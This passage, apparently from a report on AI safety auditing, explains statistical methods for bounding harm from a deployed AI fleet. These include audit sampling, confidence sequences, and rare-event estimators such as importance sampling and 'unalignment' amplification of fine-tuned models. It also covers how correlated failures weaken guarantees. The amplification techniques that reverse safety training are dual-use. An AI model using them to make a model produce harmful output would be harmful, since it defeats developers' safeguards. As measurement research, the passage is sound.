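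A bound that Norbert Gaffke proposed in 2005 avoids this. It adds one imaginary taint of 1 to the sample, averages all the taints with random weights, and takes the 95th percentile of that average over the possible weights. Vlassis and Thomas proved in 2026 that it is valid. *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) found that Gaffke's bound gave the shortest intervals of all the methods simulated. For the two taints above it gives about 16,100 units, slightly below the Stringer bound. It equals the Clopper–Pearson limit when every taint is 0 or 1, so it can't improve on the result of a clean audit. The proof requires independent draws, which auditors can ensure by returning each interaction to the pool before the next draw.

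### Caps on counting errors in elections

Election auditors also rely on caps when they carry out *risk-limiting audits*. *Risk-Limiting Audits by Stratified Union-Intersection Tests of Elections (SUITE)* (Ottoboni, Stark and colleagues, 2018) defines these as audits that have a known minimum chance of leading to a full hand count if that count would show a different outcome from the reported one. Auditors keep examining ballots until the evidence for the reported outcome is strong enough or they have counted every ballot.

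Some audits compare reported and hand-counted totals for whole batches of ballots. *Next Steps for the Colorado Risk-Limiting Audit (CORLA) Program* (2018) explains that such audits would need very large samples if nothing limited the error in a batch, because a single unexamined batch could contain an error of any size. The number of ballots in a batch limits its error. Suppose a batch of 500 ballots has 300 reported votes for the winner and 200 for the loser, a margin of 100. In the worst case, all 500 votes were really for the loser and the true margin is −500, so the reported margin is at most 600 votes too high.

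The cap in this example is larger than the number of ballots. *Checking election outcome accuracy Post-election audit sampling* (2009) notes that the error in a margin can be as high as twice the number of ballots, so a cap equal to the number of ballots can be much too low. Anyone who can count the ballots can check the correct cap, but few harm caps for AI interactions have such firm support.

### Stopping at any time

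The limits for monetary-unit sampling require auditors to fix the number of draws in advance. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) removes this restriction, so auditors can check the limit after every draw and stop when it is low enough.

Give each interaction the weight wᵢ = bᵢ/B, and let fᵢ = Xᵢ/bᵢ be its taint. The unknown quantity is m, the sum of all the wᵢfᵢ, which is the share of the exposure that turned into harm. For draw t, auditors choose a selection probability qₜ(i) for every interaction they haven't yet audited. They may base these probabilities on everything they have found so far. If interaction i comes up, they calculate

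Zₜ = wᵢfᵢ/qₜ(i).

Dividing by the selection probability corrects for the unequal chances. If auditors make an interaction ten times as likely to be drawn, its harm counts a tenth as much when it is drawn. The average of Zₜ over the possible draws is therefore the sum of wᵢfᵢ over the unaudited interactions, whatever probabilities the auditors chose.

To test a candidate value of m, auditors play an imaginary betting game. Let μₜ be the candidate value minus the harm already found. If the candidate is correct, Zₜ averages exactly μₜ. The auditors start with a wealth of 1, and draw t multiplies it by

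1 + λₜ(μₜ − Zₜ).

To set an upper limit, the auditors bet that harm is lower than the candidate value implies. They gain when a sampled interaction has little harm and lose when it has a lot. They set the stake λₜ before each draw and keep it small enough that their wealth can't become negative.

If the candidate is correct, the game is fair and the average wealth stays at 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability that wealth is at least 20 after a given draw is at most 5%. The stronger *Ville's inequality* applies the same 5% limit to the probability that wealth *ever* reaches 20. It holds because a player could stop as soon as wealth reaches 20, and stopping early can't make a fair game profitable on average. Auditors play a separate game for each candidate and reject the candidate if wealth in its game reaches 20. The sets of candidates remaining after each draw form a *confidence sequence*,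 and the probability that all of these sets contain the true value is at least 95%.

To test the candidate 0.2%, or about 22,000 units of harm in the example fleet, auditors can draw in proportion to the cap and always bet as much as they can. Each clean draw then multiplies their wealth by about 1.002. After 1,497 clean draws their wealth passes 20, and they can reject the candidate. After 3,000 clean draws the limit is again about 10,970 units, so with these bets the option to stop early does not loosen the limit as long as no draw finds harm.

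The bets are reckless, though, because one interaction that did its full capped harm would reduce the wealth to zero, and the auditors could never reject another candidate. If this happened on the 2,001st draw, the limit would stay at about 16,400 units however long they continued. If they staked half the maximum, the same harm would only halve their wealth. The limit after 3,000 draws would then be about 21,900 units if all were clean, or about 27,000 if an early draw had found a full-cap failure. Shekhar and colleagues adapt their bets to earlier draws, betting more when past gains have been large relative to their variability.

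They also add a limit that is certain rather than probable, because total harm can't exceed the harm already found plus the caps of all unaudited interactions. This limit helps most when a few records hold much of the total value.

In their simulations, auditors had 200 transactions, with large ones typically worth 10 to 1,000 times as much as small ones. The aim was a 95% confidence interval no wider than 5% of the total value. Sampling in proportion to value gave narrower intervals than uniform sampling in all four set-ups. Without the certain limit, uniform sampling never reached the target before checking all 200 transactions. But every simulated record was misstated by at least 0.1% of its value, and some by up to 50%. The experiments therefore support weighting by value, but they don't show how much the method would reduce checking when nearly every record is perfect.

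### Using AI scores that may be wrong

An operator can have an AI model score every interaction for harm. If the scores were perfect, auditors could draw each interaction with probability proportional to its actual harm. Zₜ would then be the same whichever interaction they drew, and a single draw would reveal the total. This suggests drawing in proportion to the cap multiplied by the score, which works well if each score is known to be within, say, 10% of the true value.

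Real scores have no such guarantee. Auditors would almost never select a harmful chat with a score near zero, and if they did, dividing by its tiny selection probability would make Zₜ very large. They would have to keep their bets very small to allow for this. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which auditing mainly a model's low-confidence outputs produces a sample that under-represents its confident errors.

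A safer plan is to use the classifier's scores for only some of the draws. If each draw is equally likely to follow the caps or the classifier, every interaction has at least half the selection probability it would have under the caps alone. After 3,000 clean draws, the limit is about 21,900 units, twice the limit without the classifier, because all the harm might be in interactions the classifier scored zero. A classifier can greatly improve the chance of finding failures, but relying on it weakens the guarantee when auditors find none.

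Shekhar and colleagues have another method that can use unreliable scores without changing how auditors draw. The operator has a score for every interaction, so it can calculate the average score expected from a draw. The method subtracts this average from the drawn interaction's score, multiplies the difference by a number βₜ, and adds the result to Zₜ. The added term averages zero, so the game stays fair even if the scores are worthless. If the scores are good, they explain part of the variation in Zₜ, and the limit falls faster. The method learns βₜ from earlier draws and moves it towards zero if the scores don't help.

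A test of this method used 21,616 house sales in King County, Washington, with the sale prices as recorded values and invented misstatements. Scores that had a correlation of 0.71 with the misstatements reduced the number of audits, and scores with a correlation of 0.82 reduced it more. The benefit would be much smaller for very rare failures, because almost every taint is zero and there is little variation for the scores to explain.

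*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach with a method called ATLAS. It predicts how each label in a dataset might be wrong, then directs most expert checks to large groups of records with uncertain predictions. It draws some records without using the predictions, so every record has some chance of selection. On 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, ATLAS needed a median of 603 expert checks to estimate the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points, compared with 4,021 for an older method that draws records uniformly. Both methods' guarantees hold whenever auditors choose to stop, and ATLAS's guarantee holds even if its predictions are bad.

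These savings are for a much easier target, since 2 percentage points is 200,000 failures in a fleet of ten million interactions. For failures as rare as those in the example fleet, the lower bound by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari still applies, whatever scoring system is used.

Replacing human auditors with an AI judge is riskier than using the judge's scores to guide them. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a judge's error rates can depend on the records of agent behaviour it reads, so rates measured on one agent may be wrong for another. It recommends a random audit with known selection probabilities and a confidence sequence.

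An audit's guarantee also depends on whose judgement the audit uses. *SemReuse* (Tran-Truong, Kieu and colleagues, 2027) describes a system that filters a large collection of documents and avoids most of the model calls by reusing earlier answers. It audits random samples of the reused answers, so a wrong guess about which answers it can reuse makes the system less efficient but leaves the guarantee intact. In tests on up to 804,414 records, it cut model calls by a factor of between 2.4 and 15.4. But the guarantee is relative to the answers the language model would have given, which may differ from a person's. Likewise, an operator that uses an AI judge to decide which interactions were harmful would get a limit on what the judge classifies as harm.

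### Why past harm doesn't require independence

The calculations in this section do not assume that interactions fail independently. Shekhar and colleagues point out that because past harm is fixed, the only randomness in such an audit comes from the choice of records. The auditors control that choice, so they can draw records independently even if the failures depended on one another.

Suppose a faulty update caused 10,000 chats to fail within one hour, each doing one unit of harm. The probability that 3,000 proportional draws miss all of them is about 6.5%, the same as if the failures had been independent and spread over the month. If the audit finds no harm, the limit in both cases is 10,970 units, which is above the true total. Bennett's inequality requires independence, so it doesn't guarantee a bound when failures share a cause.

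Auditors lose this advantage if they draw whole groups but analyse the interactions as if each had been drawn separately. Suppose they choose one day at random from a 30-day month and audit 3,000 of that day's interactions. If the update was faulty for only one day, they have a 29 in 30 chance of missing the fault.

Some modern methods also give up the advantage because they estimate a different quantity. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines AI judgements of every item with human audits and lets auditors stop at any time. But it estimates the average of an unknown distribution and assumes that each item is an independent draw from it. An operator could use it to estimate an underlying failure rate only if one interaction's failure doesn't make another's more likely.

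### What the limit depends on

Auditors can only draw interactions that are in the log. If the log is missing 1% of the example fleet's agent tasks, those 990 tasks could have done 9,900 units of harm. The operator has to add this to the limit, which rises from about 10,970 units to about 20,900. If auditors draw an interaction they can't examine, perhaps because the user deleted it, they have to count it as having done its full capped harm. Election auditors face the same difficulty with paper ballots, and Ottoboni and colleagues call for a separate audit of whether the paper trail is trustworthy.

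The caps also have to be at least as large as the actual harms. Monetary-unit sampling assumes that no error exceeds the recorded value, which is true of overstated records but not of understated ones. A debt recorded at $100 may really be $10,000, and a debt recorded at zero can never be drawn. The National Research Council panel reports that errors in inventory records were understatements about as often as overstatements. The equivalent for an AI fleet is a chat with a cap of one unit that did 5,000 units of harm. It has only about a 1 in 3,700 chance of being among 3,000 draws. If such chats are possible, the audit bounds only the harm that each interaction did up to its cap.

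The selection has to be random, with probabilities that the auditors know. The operator should fix the log and the caps before anyone generates the random numbers. Otherwise, staff could alter the records of interactions they know will be selected, or lower the caps on interactions they know did harm.

Auditors also have to be able to see the harm. The log of a chat about medication shows the advice but not whether the user followed it or became ill. For harms like this, the operator can contact users or wait for complaints before closing the audit, but both methods still miss some cases. The operator can also get a cautious limit by counting dangerous advice as if it had done its full capped harm. Even when the evidence is in the log, the operator has to raise the limit to allow for harm that auditors fail to recognise.

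Even a perfect audit limits only past harm, and a new update could make next month's total far higher.

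## Estimating failure probabilities too small to observe directly

To bound next month's harm, the operator of an AI system needs failure probabilities for interactions that haven't happened yet. Flood insurers get such probabilities from physical models of flooding, but the operator can run the AI system itself, as often as its budget allows. A language model writes its output in tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An operator with full access to the model can therefore calculate the exact probability of any output by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

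A prompt's failure probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the outputs that count as failures, but there are far too many possible outputs to list. Researchers have proposed several methods that avoid listing them. Some give a *point estimate*, a single best guess that may be too high or too low, and others give a *lower bound*, which the true probability can't be below. A Bennett-type bound on total harm stays conservative only if it uses an upper confidence limit, like those from random audits.

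### Running the same prompt many times

The simplest method is to run a prompt n times and count the failures. If the failure probability is p, the relative standard error of the estimate is about 1/√(np), so reducing this error to 10% takes about 100/p outputs. A probability of 1 in 100,000 requires 10 million outputs. A probability of 1 in a billion requires 100 billion, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

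Angell and colleagues generated more than three million answers per model, but a request with a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 would still have about a 90% chance of producing no harmful answer among the 10,000 answers generated for it.

Repeated sampling gives a valid upper limit on the failure probability, because the Clopper–Pearson formula applies to outputs as well as to audits. For example, *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a test that found no cases of one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini, which gives a 95% upper limit of 0.11%.

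### Sampling from a model that fails more often

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of outputs needed by drawing them from a changed model that fails more often, then correcting for the change. Each failure y gets the weight p(y)/q(y), where p(y) is the original model's probability of producing y and q(y) is the changed model's. The estimated failure probability is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of outputs drawn.

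Suppose the original model fails on a prompt 1 time in 100,000, and the changed model fails 1 time in 10. If the changed model makes every failing output 10,000 times as likely, each failure has a weight of 1/10,000. A sample of 1,000 outputs from the changed model would contain about 100 failures, and the estimate would be 100 × (1/10,000)/1,000, or 1 in 100,000. Its relative standard error is about 9%. Sampling the original model directly would take about 11 million outputs to reach the same precision.

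Angell and colleagues make the changed model by *activation steering*, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations as it generates text. They get the vector by comparing the average activations for harmful and harmless examples. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer outputs than repeated sampling to match its results, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 outputs.

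Yang and colleagues retrain a copy of the model in small steps. Each step makes the event more likely, and a penalty stops the copy from drifting too far from the original. They tested the method on more than 300 events in two small models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2. Most of the events were harmless, such as a particular token appearing somewhere in the output, because the true probabilities of such events can be calculated precisely. For token events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as repeated sampling, even with training included. With 128 outputs per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates for these rare events were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

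Both methods return point estimates. These are unbiased (correct on average) if the changed model can produce every failing output that the original can, but a single estimate can still be badly wrong.

### One missed kind of failure

Suppose the prompt in the example can also fail in a second way, with a probability of 2 in 100,000, so that the true failure probability is 3 in 100,000. The changed model still produces the first kind of failure 1 time in 10, but it produces the second kind only once in a million outputs. A sample of 1,000 outputs has a 99.9% chance of containing no failure of the second kind, in which case the estimate is about 1 in 100,000, a third of the true value. The sample still looks reliable, because it contains about 100 failures with equal weights.

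In the other 0.1% of samples, the second kind of failure appears, usually once. Its weight is 20, so it adds 20/1,000 and raises the estimate to 2%, nearly 700 times the true value. These rare overestimates make the method unbiased, but an operator who runs it once will almost certainly get the low figure.

In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, a study of safety tests for self-driving cars, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove that this can happen even in a very simple problem. The task is to estimate the probability that a standard normal variable is above γ or below −kγ, using samples centred on γ. With γ = 4 and k = 0.75, the true probability is about 1 in 720, and nearly all of it comes from values below −3. Samples centred on 4 almost never fall there, so the estimate is about 1 in 32,000, yet the error calculated from the sample looks small.

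One remedy is to have the original model write some of the outputs. If a coin toss decides which model writes each output, no weight can exceed 2, so a single failure can't inflate the estimate as much. But the second kind of failure would still appear only about once in 100,000 outputs. If only the original model produces a kind of failure, and does so with probability 0.6%, there is a 5% chance that 1,000 such outputs would include no failures of that kind. A 95% upper limit therefore can't be lower than 0.6% without some assumption about unseen failures. If the original model wrote all 1,000 outputs and none were failures, the limit would be 0.3%.

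Angell and colleagues instead mix the two models at every token. The mixture can write anything the original model can, but the largest possible weight grows exponentially with the length of the output. With equal shares of each model and 100 tokens, that weight is 2¹⁰⁰.

Arief and colleagues obtain an upper bound under the strong assumption that if a situation is dangerous, any situation with higher values of every input is dangerous too. A classifier can then learn a region that is certain to contain every dangerous situation, and importance sampling estimates the probability of that larger region. If the classifier is poor, the bound is too high but still correct. A follow-up, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021), shows that other popular methods can give undetected underestimates even when the assumption holds. The assumption might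 be reasonable for speeds and distances in traffic, but there is no obvious way to order the possible outputs of a language model like this.

### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

Reichherzer and colleagues extrapolate from a model that fails often to one that rarely does. They study models *fine-tuned* (trained further) to avoid some failure, such as writing insecure code. Their method, ALE, requires the model's token probabilities before and after fine-tuning.

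The first step is to amplify the failure by reversing the effect of the training. If M is the earlier model and N the fine-tuned one, the amplified model gives each possible next token u a probability with the logarithm

log p_M(u) + α[log p_M(u) − log p_N(u)] − a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

This is the fine-tuned model at α = −1 and the earlier model at α = 0. A positive α moves it further toward failure.

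The second step finds a good value of α. The log of the failure rate rises roughly linearly with α over some range, then levels off as failures become common. The researchers find the upper end of this linear range without labelling any outputs, by measuring how much the amplified model's token probabilities differ from the earlier model's.

The third step is to generate 1,024 outputs at that α and label each as a failure or not. In one example, with α = 4.5, 124 were failures. Extrapolating back to the fine-tuned model also requires the slope of the line. Since the failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing outputs, the slope of its logarithm equals the average rate, over failures, at which an output's log-probability rises with α. ALE computes this from the token probabilities, so one batch gives both the failure rate and the slope.

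The final estimate is sensitive to the slope because the extrapolation is long. It runs from α = 4.5 to −1, a distance of 5.5, so an error of 0.2 in the slope changes the estimate by a factor of e^1.1, or about three.

The researchers compared ALE with direct counts for 41 failure rates, the lowest a few in 100,000. All the rates came from fine-tuned versions of one model, Qwen3-8B, writing short pieces of code. ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of the 41 rates. The researchers also tried two forms of importance sampling, one that reweights ALE's own outputs and one that uses extra labelled outputs to choose the value of α. The second form was the most accurate for very short expressions, which can fail in only one way, but it needed about four times as many labels as ALE.

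For longer functions, which can fail in several ways, the reweighted estimates were sometimes wrong by orders of magnitude. The table gives five of the twelve results for functions, each as a ratio of the estimate to the direct count. Coverage is the share of directly counted failures whose code also appeared among ALE's amplified failures.

| Coverage | Failure rate by direct count | ALE | ALE's outputs, reweighted | Importance sampling with extra labels |
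|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 in 100,000 | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| 0% | 10 in 100,000 | 0.86 | 11 | 0.39 |
| 12% | 8 in 100,000 | 0.12 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| 90% | 390 in 100,000 | 5.03 | 1.32 | 1.55 |
| 97% | 19 in 100,000 | 1.88 | 1.08 | 0.70 |

In the first row, both reweighted estimates were more than 60 times too low. The 95% interval for the first ran from 0.008 to 0.02 times the direct count, so even its upper end was too low to serve as a safe limit. Such intervals come from resampling the same batch, so they can't account for kinds of failure that the batch doesn't contain. In the second row, one heavily weighted failure made an estimate 11 times too high.

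ALE's own estimates were better when coverage was low, though one was about eight times too low. Reweighting was usually closer when coverage was high. An operator can't use coverage to choose between ALE and reweighting, because measuring it requires the direct count that these methods are meant to replace. ALE returns a point estimate, not an upper limit, even though 37 results agreed with direct counts.

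### Copying the promising outputs

*Weighted ensemble sampling* uses only the original model, so it avoids the risk of missing failures that a changed model would rarely write. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many outputs at once and pause at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end in failure. They add copies to groups with few outputs and drop some from groups with many, keeping each group's total weight the same.

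Suppose there are 100 unfinished outputs, each with weight 0.01, and two of them look dangerous. The method might continue 50 copies drawn from those two, each with weight 0.02/50 = 0.0004, and 50 of the others, each with weight 0.98/50 = 0.0196. If three of the dangerous copies end in failure and none of the others do, the estimated failure probability is 3 × 0.0004 = 0.0012, or 0.12%.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the outputs are grouped, but good grouping makes it more precise. They tested the method on a small model that writes children's stories, with a toxic story as the rare event. For one prompt, about a million ordinary samples put the probability of a toxic story at 1.24 in 100,000. Their best version used 14,336 samples per run and averaged 1.29 in 100,000 over repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 2.0 in 100,000. Because the standard deviation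 exceeds the average, a few high results probably raised the average and most runs were probably too low. This version was about twice as efficient as repeated sampling, while random grouping was a fifth as efficient.

The method is more useful if the operator later changes its definition of harm. In another test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after generating the samples, which raised the true probability to about 29 in 100,000. The weighted ensemble, reusing the old samples, gave a point estimate of 28.5 in 100,000. The activation-steering method estimated only 12 in 100,000 because it had concentrated on the most toxic stories.

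*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes another alternative, which explores outputs by repeatedly making small changes to them. When Yang and colleagues used it to search for events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, they found none.

### Scoring the estimates

When these estimates are wrong, it matters in which direction. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that takes this into account. For a true probability q and an estimate p, the penalty is

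∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p,

where α here sets how much worse it is to be too low than too high. At α = 1.5, an estimate three times too low gets nearly the same penalty as one three times too high. At α = 2, the low estimate's penalty is about twice as large, and for errors of a factor of ten it is nearly five times as large. The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when an estimate is zero. Some earlier scores became infinite in that case, so researchers had to adjust the estimates using the true answers before they could compare methods.

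The choice of α can change which method scores best. Parulekar and Liu compared two methods for estimating probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, using very small models. Their method mostly scored best when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but the other, which tends to overestimate, scored best when underestimates counted for much more. They suggest that such a method may suit cautious audits better.

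But a method that tends to overestimate doesn't necessarily give upper limits, because it has no stated chance of error. The score doesn't favor upper limits either, because someone unsure of q minimizes their expected penalty by reporting the average of the values they consider possible, whatever the value of α. The score is therefore useful for choosing between estimators, but an operator who needs a limit has to check separately how often the reported values fall below the true ones.

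### Lower bounds from searching possible outputs

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search for harmful outputs and add up their exact probabilities. They treat the possible outputs as a tree that branches at every token, and explore the branches that seem most likely to lead to harm. They assume that once a partial output is harmful, nothing the model writes afterwards can make it harmless, so they can stop there and count the probability of the whole branch.

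The sum is a lower bound on the probability of harm, and it holds with certainty rather than with 95% confidence. A poor search can only miss harmful outputs, which makes the bound lower but still valid. An operator has to trust only the classifier that decides what counts as harmful, which in some of the tests was a list of forbidden words.

For one request about explosives, a search that generated 1,000 tokens showed that Llama 3.2 3B had at least a 4 in 10 million probability of giving a harmful answer. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful answers, so it gave a lower bound of zero and an upper bound of about 5%. That upper bound is roughly 100,000 times the lower bound from the search.

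If a developer had claimed that this request gets a harmful answer at most once in 10 million times, the search would have refuted the claim, but it could never confirm it, because the branches it didn't explore might contain far more harm. In principle, the same tree could also give an upper bound on the probability of harm, which is 1 minus the total probability of the outputs known to be harmless. To get that bound down to 1 in 100,000, the search would have to find harmless outputs with a total probability of 99.999%.

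### From one prompt to millions

Most of these methods estimate the failure probability for a fixed prompt, while a fleet receives millions of different prompts. An operator could pick 3,000 prompts at random and apply one of the methods to each. If every prompt fails about once in 100,000 times, this works much better than 3,000 audits, because the method could estimate the rate from any one of the prompts. But if 1 prompt in 100,000 always fails and the others never do, there is a 97% chance that the sample contains none of the dangerous prompts.

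Real prompts seem to differ enormously in their probability of causing a failure. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would comply was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most dangerous of 25 rewordings.

Jones and colleagues try to predict how high failure probabilities will get in a large deployment from a small sample of prompts. They measure each sampled prompt's failure probability, take the ten highest, and extrapolate using *extreme value theory*, the statistics of maximums. In their model, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by a constant. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts typically has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of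 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. Each tenfold increase then shrinks the exponent by a third, so the worst of 10,000 would have about 10^−2.7 and the worst of 100,000 about 10^−1.8, or 1.7%. If the figure for 100 prompts had been 10⁻⁷ instead, the forecast for 100,000 would be about 5%.

Jones and colleagues ran their main tests on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances, and mostly used the probability of one specific harmful answer. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Of these forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten and 34% were too low. Among forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. Jones and colleagues also forecast the probability of at least one harmful answer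 in the whole deployment, with an average error of a factor of about 20 when they used 1,000 prompts.

These are point estimates without uncertainty limits, which Jones and colleagues leave to future work. The method also assumes that the sampled prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in deployment. They tested extrapolations of up to about three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 prompts to the ten million interactions in the example fleet would require four.

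### What a low estimate does to the bound

Suppose the operator of the example fleet uses one of these methods, and every failure probability comes out too low by a factor of three. The operator calculates an expected harm of 199 units and, with B₁, a 99% limit of 349. The true expected harm is 597 units, with a standard deviation of about 60, so the limit is about four standard deviations below the mean. Total harm would exceed the limit in more than 99.9% of months, instead of the intended 1% at most.

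Even if only the estimated probability for agent tasks is too low by a factor of three, the true expected harm is 397 units, which is still above the limit. Independent errors for many prompts would partly cancel out, as they did in the flood study. But a method that misses one kind of failure is likely to miss it for many prompts, and then the errors are all in the same direction.

Overestimates are much less serious, because they only make the limit higher than necessary. An operator could therefore multiply every estimate by three as a safety margin. For the example fleet, this would raise the limit from 349 to about 820 units, and the new limit would hold as long as no estimate was more than three times too low. ALE's worst result for a function was about eight times too low, so a factor of three would not have been enough.

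## Repeated users and similar prompts

An operator can know every failure probability exactly and still set the limit on total harm too low, because failures may come in groups. Suppose 990,000 users have ten chats each, for a total of 9.9 million, as in the example fleet. Each chat does one unit of harm with probability 1 in 100,000, so expected harm is 99 units. If the chats fail independently, Bennett's inequality gives a 99% limit of about 131 units. Now suppose a user's ten chats always fail together, perhaps because a saved memory carries the same false belief into all of them. Each chat's failure probability is unchanged, but total harm now exceeds 131 units about 13% of the time.

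Groups also form in testing, when several prompts paraphrase one request or a model answers the same prompt several times. The methods in this section assume that different groups fail independently, or at least that the operator knows which groups might not. A cause shared by all users, such as a faulty update, violates that assumption.

### The design effect

Suppose that a group has m interactions, each with variance σ², and that every pair in the group has correlation ρ. The variance of the group's total is the sum of the m variances plus a covariance of ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs:

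mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*. It is 1 if the interactions are uncorrelated and m if they always fail together.

If one interaction in a group has failed, any other fails with probability p + ρ(1 − p), which is almost exactly ρ when p is tiny. Even with a correlation of 0.1, one failed chat raises the failure probability of each of the same user's other chats from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 10.

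Dividing the size of a sample by the design effect gives its *effective sample size*. Kaur calculates that groups of 10 with a correlation of 0.1 have a design effect of 1.9. With groups of 25 it is 3.4, which makes the effective sample size about 29% of the nominal size. A test with 3,000 prompts in groups of 25 would be about as precise as one with 880 unrelated prompts.

When groups differ in size, the average group size is too low a value for m, because large groups contain more pairs. If 900,000 users have 10 chats each and 9,000 users have 100 each, the average user has 10.9 chats, but the average chat belongs to a user with 18.2 chats. The formula should use 18.2 for m.

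Random audits of single interactions mostly avoid the problem. If auditors draw 3,000 of the 9.9 million chats and each user has ten, only about four pairs in the sample will come from the same user. The design effect matters much more for the variance of the fleet's total and for tests built from related prompts.

### Several answers to one prompt

The Claude 2 test discussed earlier produced grouped data because the model answered each prompt five times. If each of the four flagged prompts had at least one harmful answer, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 answers were harmful, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%.

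Kaur cites a remark in Anthropic's report that one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its answers. That is far above the average rate, so answers to the same prompt were clearly correlated, although one prompt is too little evidence to estimate ρ. If ρ were 0.5, the design effect would be 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, and the 1,640 answers would be equivalent to about 547 independent ones.

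Readers of safety reports usually can't make this correction. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator. None of the documents described how the results depended on one another.

### Clean results from related prompts

An effective sample size is only an approximation. The Clopper–Pearson limit requires a whole number of independent trials, so Kaur advises against applying it to an effective sample size. She recommends modelling the dependence directly, for example with a *beta-binomial model*.

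In this model, each family of related prompts has its own failure probability, drawn at random from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. The distribution has mean p, and its spread determines the correlation ρ. Once a family has its probability, its prompts fail independently. The probability that all m prompts in a family pass is the product, for j from 0 to m − 1, of

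1 − p(1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ + jρ).

The fraction is the probability that the next prompt fails after j others in the family have passed. It starts at p and falls with each pass, because a family that keeps passing probably has a low failure probability. With ρ = 0.1, it is 0.27p by the 25th prompt, so later paraphrases add much less evidence than the first.

Suppose a model passes a test of 3,000 prompts, made up of 120 families of 25 similar prompts. The 95% upper limit on its failure rate for prompts of this kind depends heavily on how strongly we assume results within a family are related.

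| Assumption | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| All prompts independent | 0.10% |
| Beta-binomial model, ρ = 0.1 | 0.20% |
| Any spread of family failure probabilities, ρ = 0.1 | 0.27% |
| Effective sample size, ρ = 0.1 | 0.34% |
| Each family passes or fails as a whole | 2.5% |

The beta-binomial limit is correct only if the beta distribution describes the families well. In the worst case with the same correlation, most families never fail and the rest fail about 10% of the time, which gives the 0.27% in the third row. In this example, the limit from the effective sample size is conservative.

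A clean test also contains no information about ρ, so the operator has to take it from other tests or assume a cautious value. Prompts with similar meanings aren't necessarily highly correlated, since Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request can greatly change its failure probability. Testers who can choose should cover more families instead of writing more paraphrases for each one. With 3,000 unrelated prompts, they could use the limit in the first row.

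### What user and message rates show

OpenAI estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared for 0.07% of weekly users but in only 0.01% of messages. Its October 2025 figures show a similar gap for unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT, at 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. The user and message rates for suicide can't be compared because the user rate counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message rate also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

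A gap between the two rates doesn't prove that flagged messages cluster. If every user sent seven messages a week and flagged messages were scattered at random, a message rate of 0.01% would produce a user rate of about 0.07%. If users instead averaged 28 messages, there would be 0.0028 flagged messages per user, or four for each of the 0.07% of users who were flagged. If messages were flagged independently at such a low rate, almost no user would have several, so an average of four would be strong evidence of clustering. OpenAI did not publish the average number of messages alongside these rates.

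Even with that number, the two rates would give only a lower limit on the correlation, while a conservative bound on total harm needs an upper limit. If every user sent 28 messages, an average of four flagged messages would imply a correlation of at least (4 − 1)/(28 − 1), or 0.11. The correlation could be much higher if a few users sent most of the flagged messages.

Detection errors also complicate the comparison. OpenAI accepts some false positives to find more real cases, and isolated false alarms would make clustering look weaker than it is. In a separate post on how ChatGPT recognises context in sensitive conversations, OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be spread across messages, so a conversation may be worrying even if no single message is.

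Even clear clustering of distress wouldn't show that failures cluster, since a distressed user might get good answers every time or the same bad advice in every conversation. To measure how much failures cluster, the operator could take each failure found in a random audit and examine the same user's other interactions. The share of those interactions that also failed estimates ρ, though only roughly when audits find few failures.

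### Treating each user as one item

The simplest way to keep a guaranteed bound is to add up the harm from each user's interactions and treat the user as a single item. The user's harm cap is the sum of the interactions' caps. The variance of the user's total harm is at most this cap multiplied by the user's expected total harm, however the interactions depend on one another. If users are independent of each other, all the earlier inequalities apply, with users in place of interactions.

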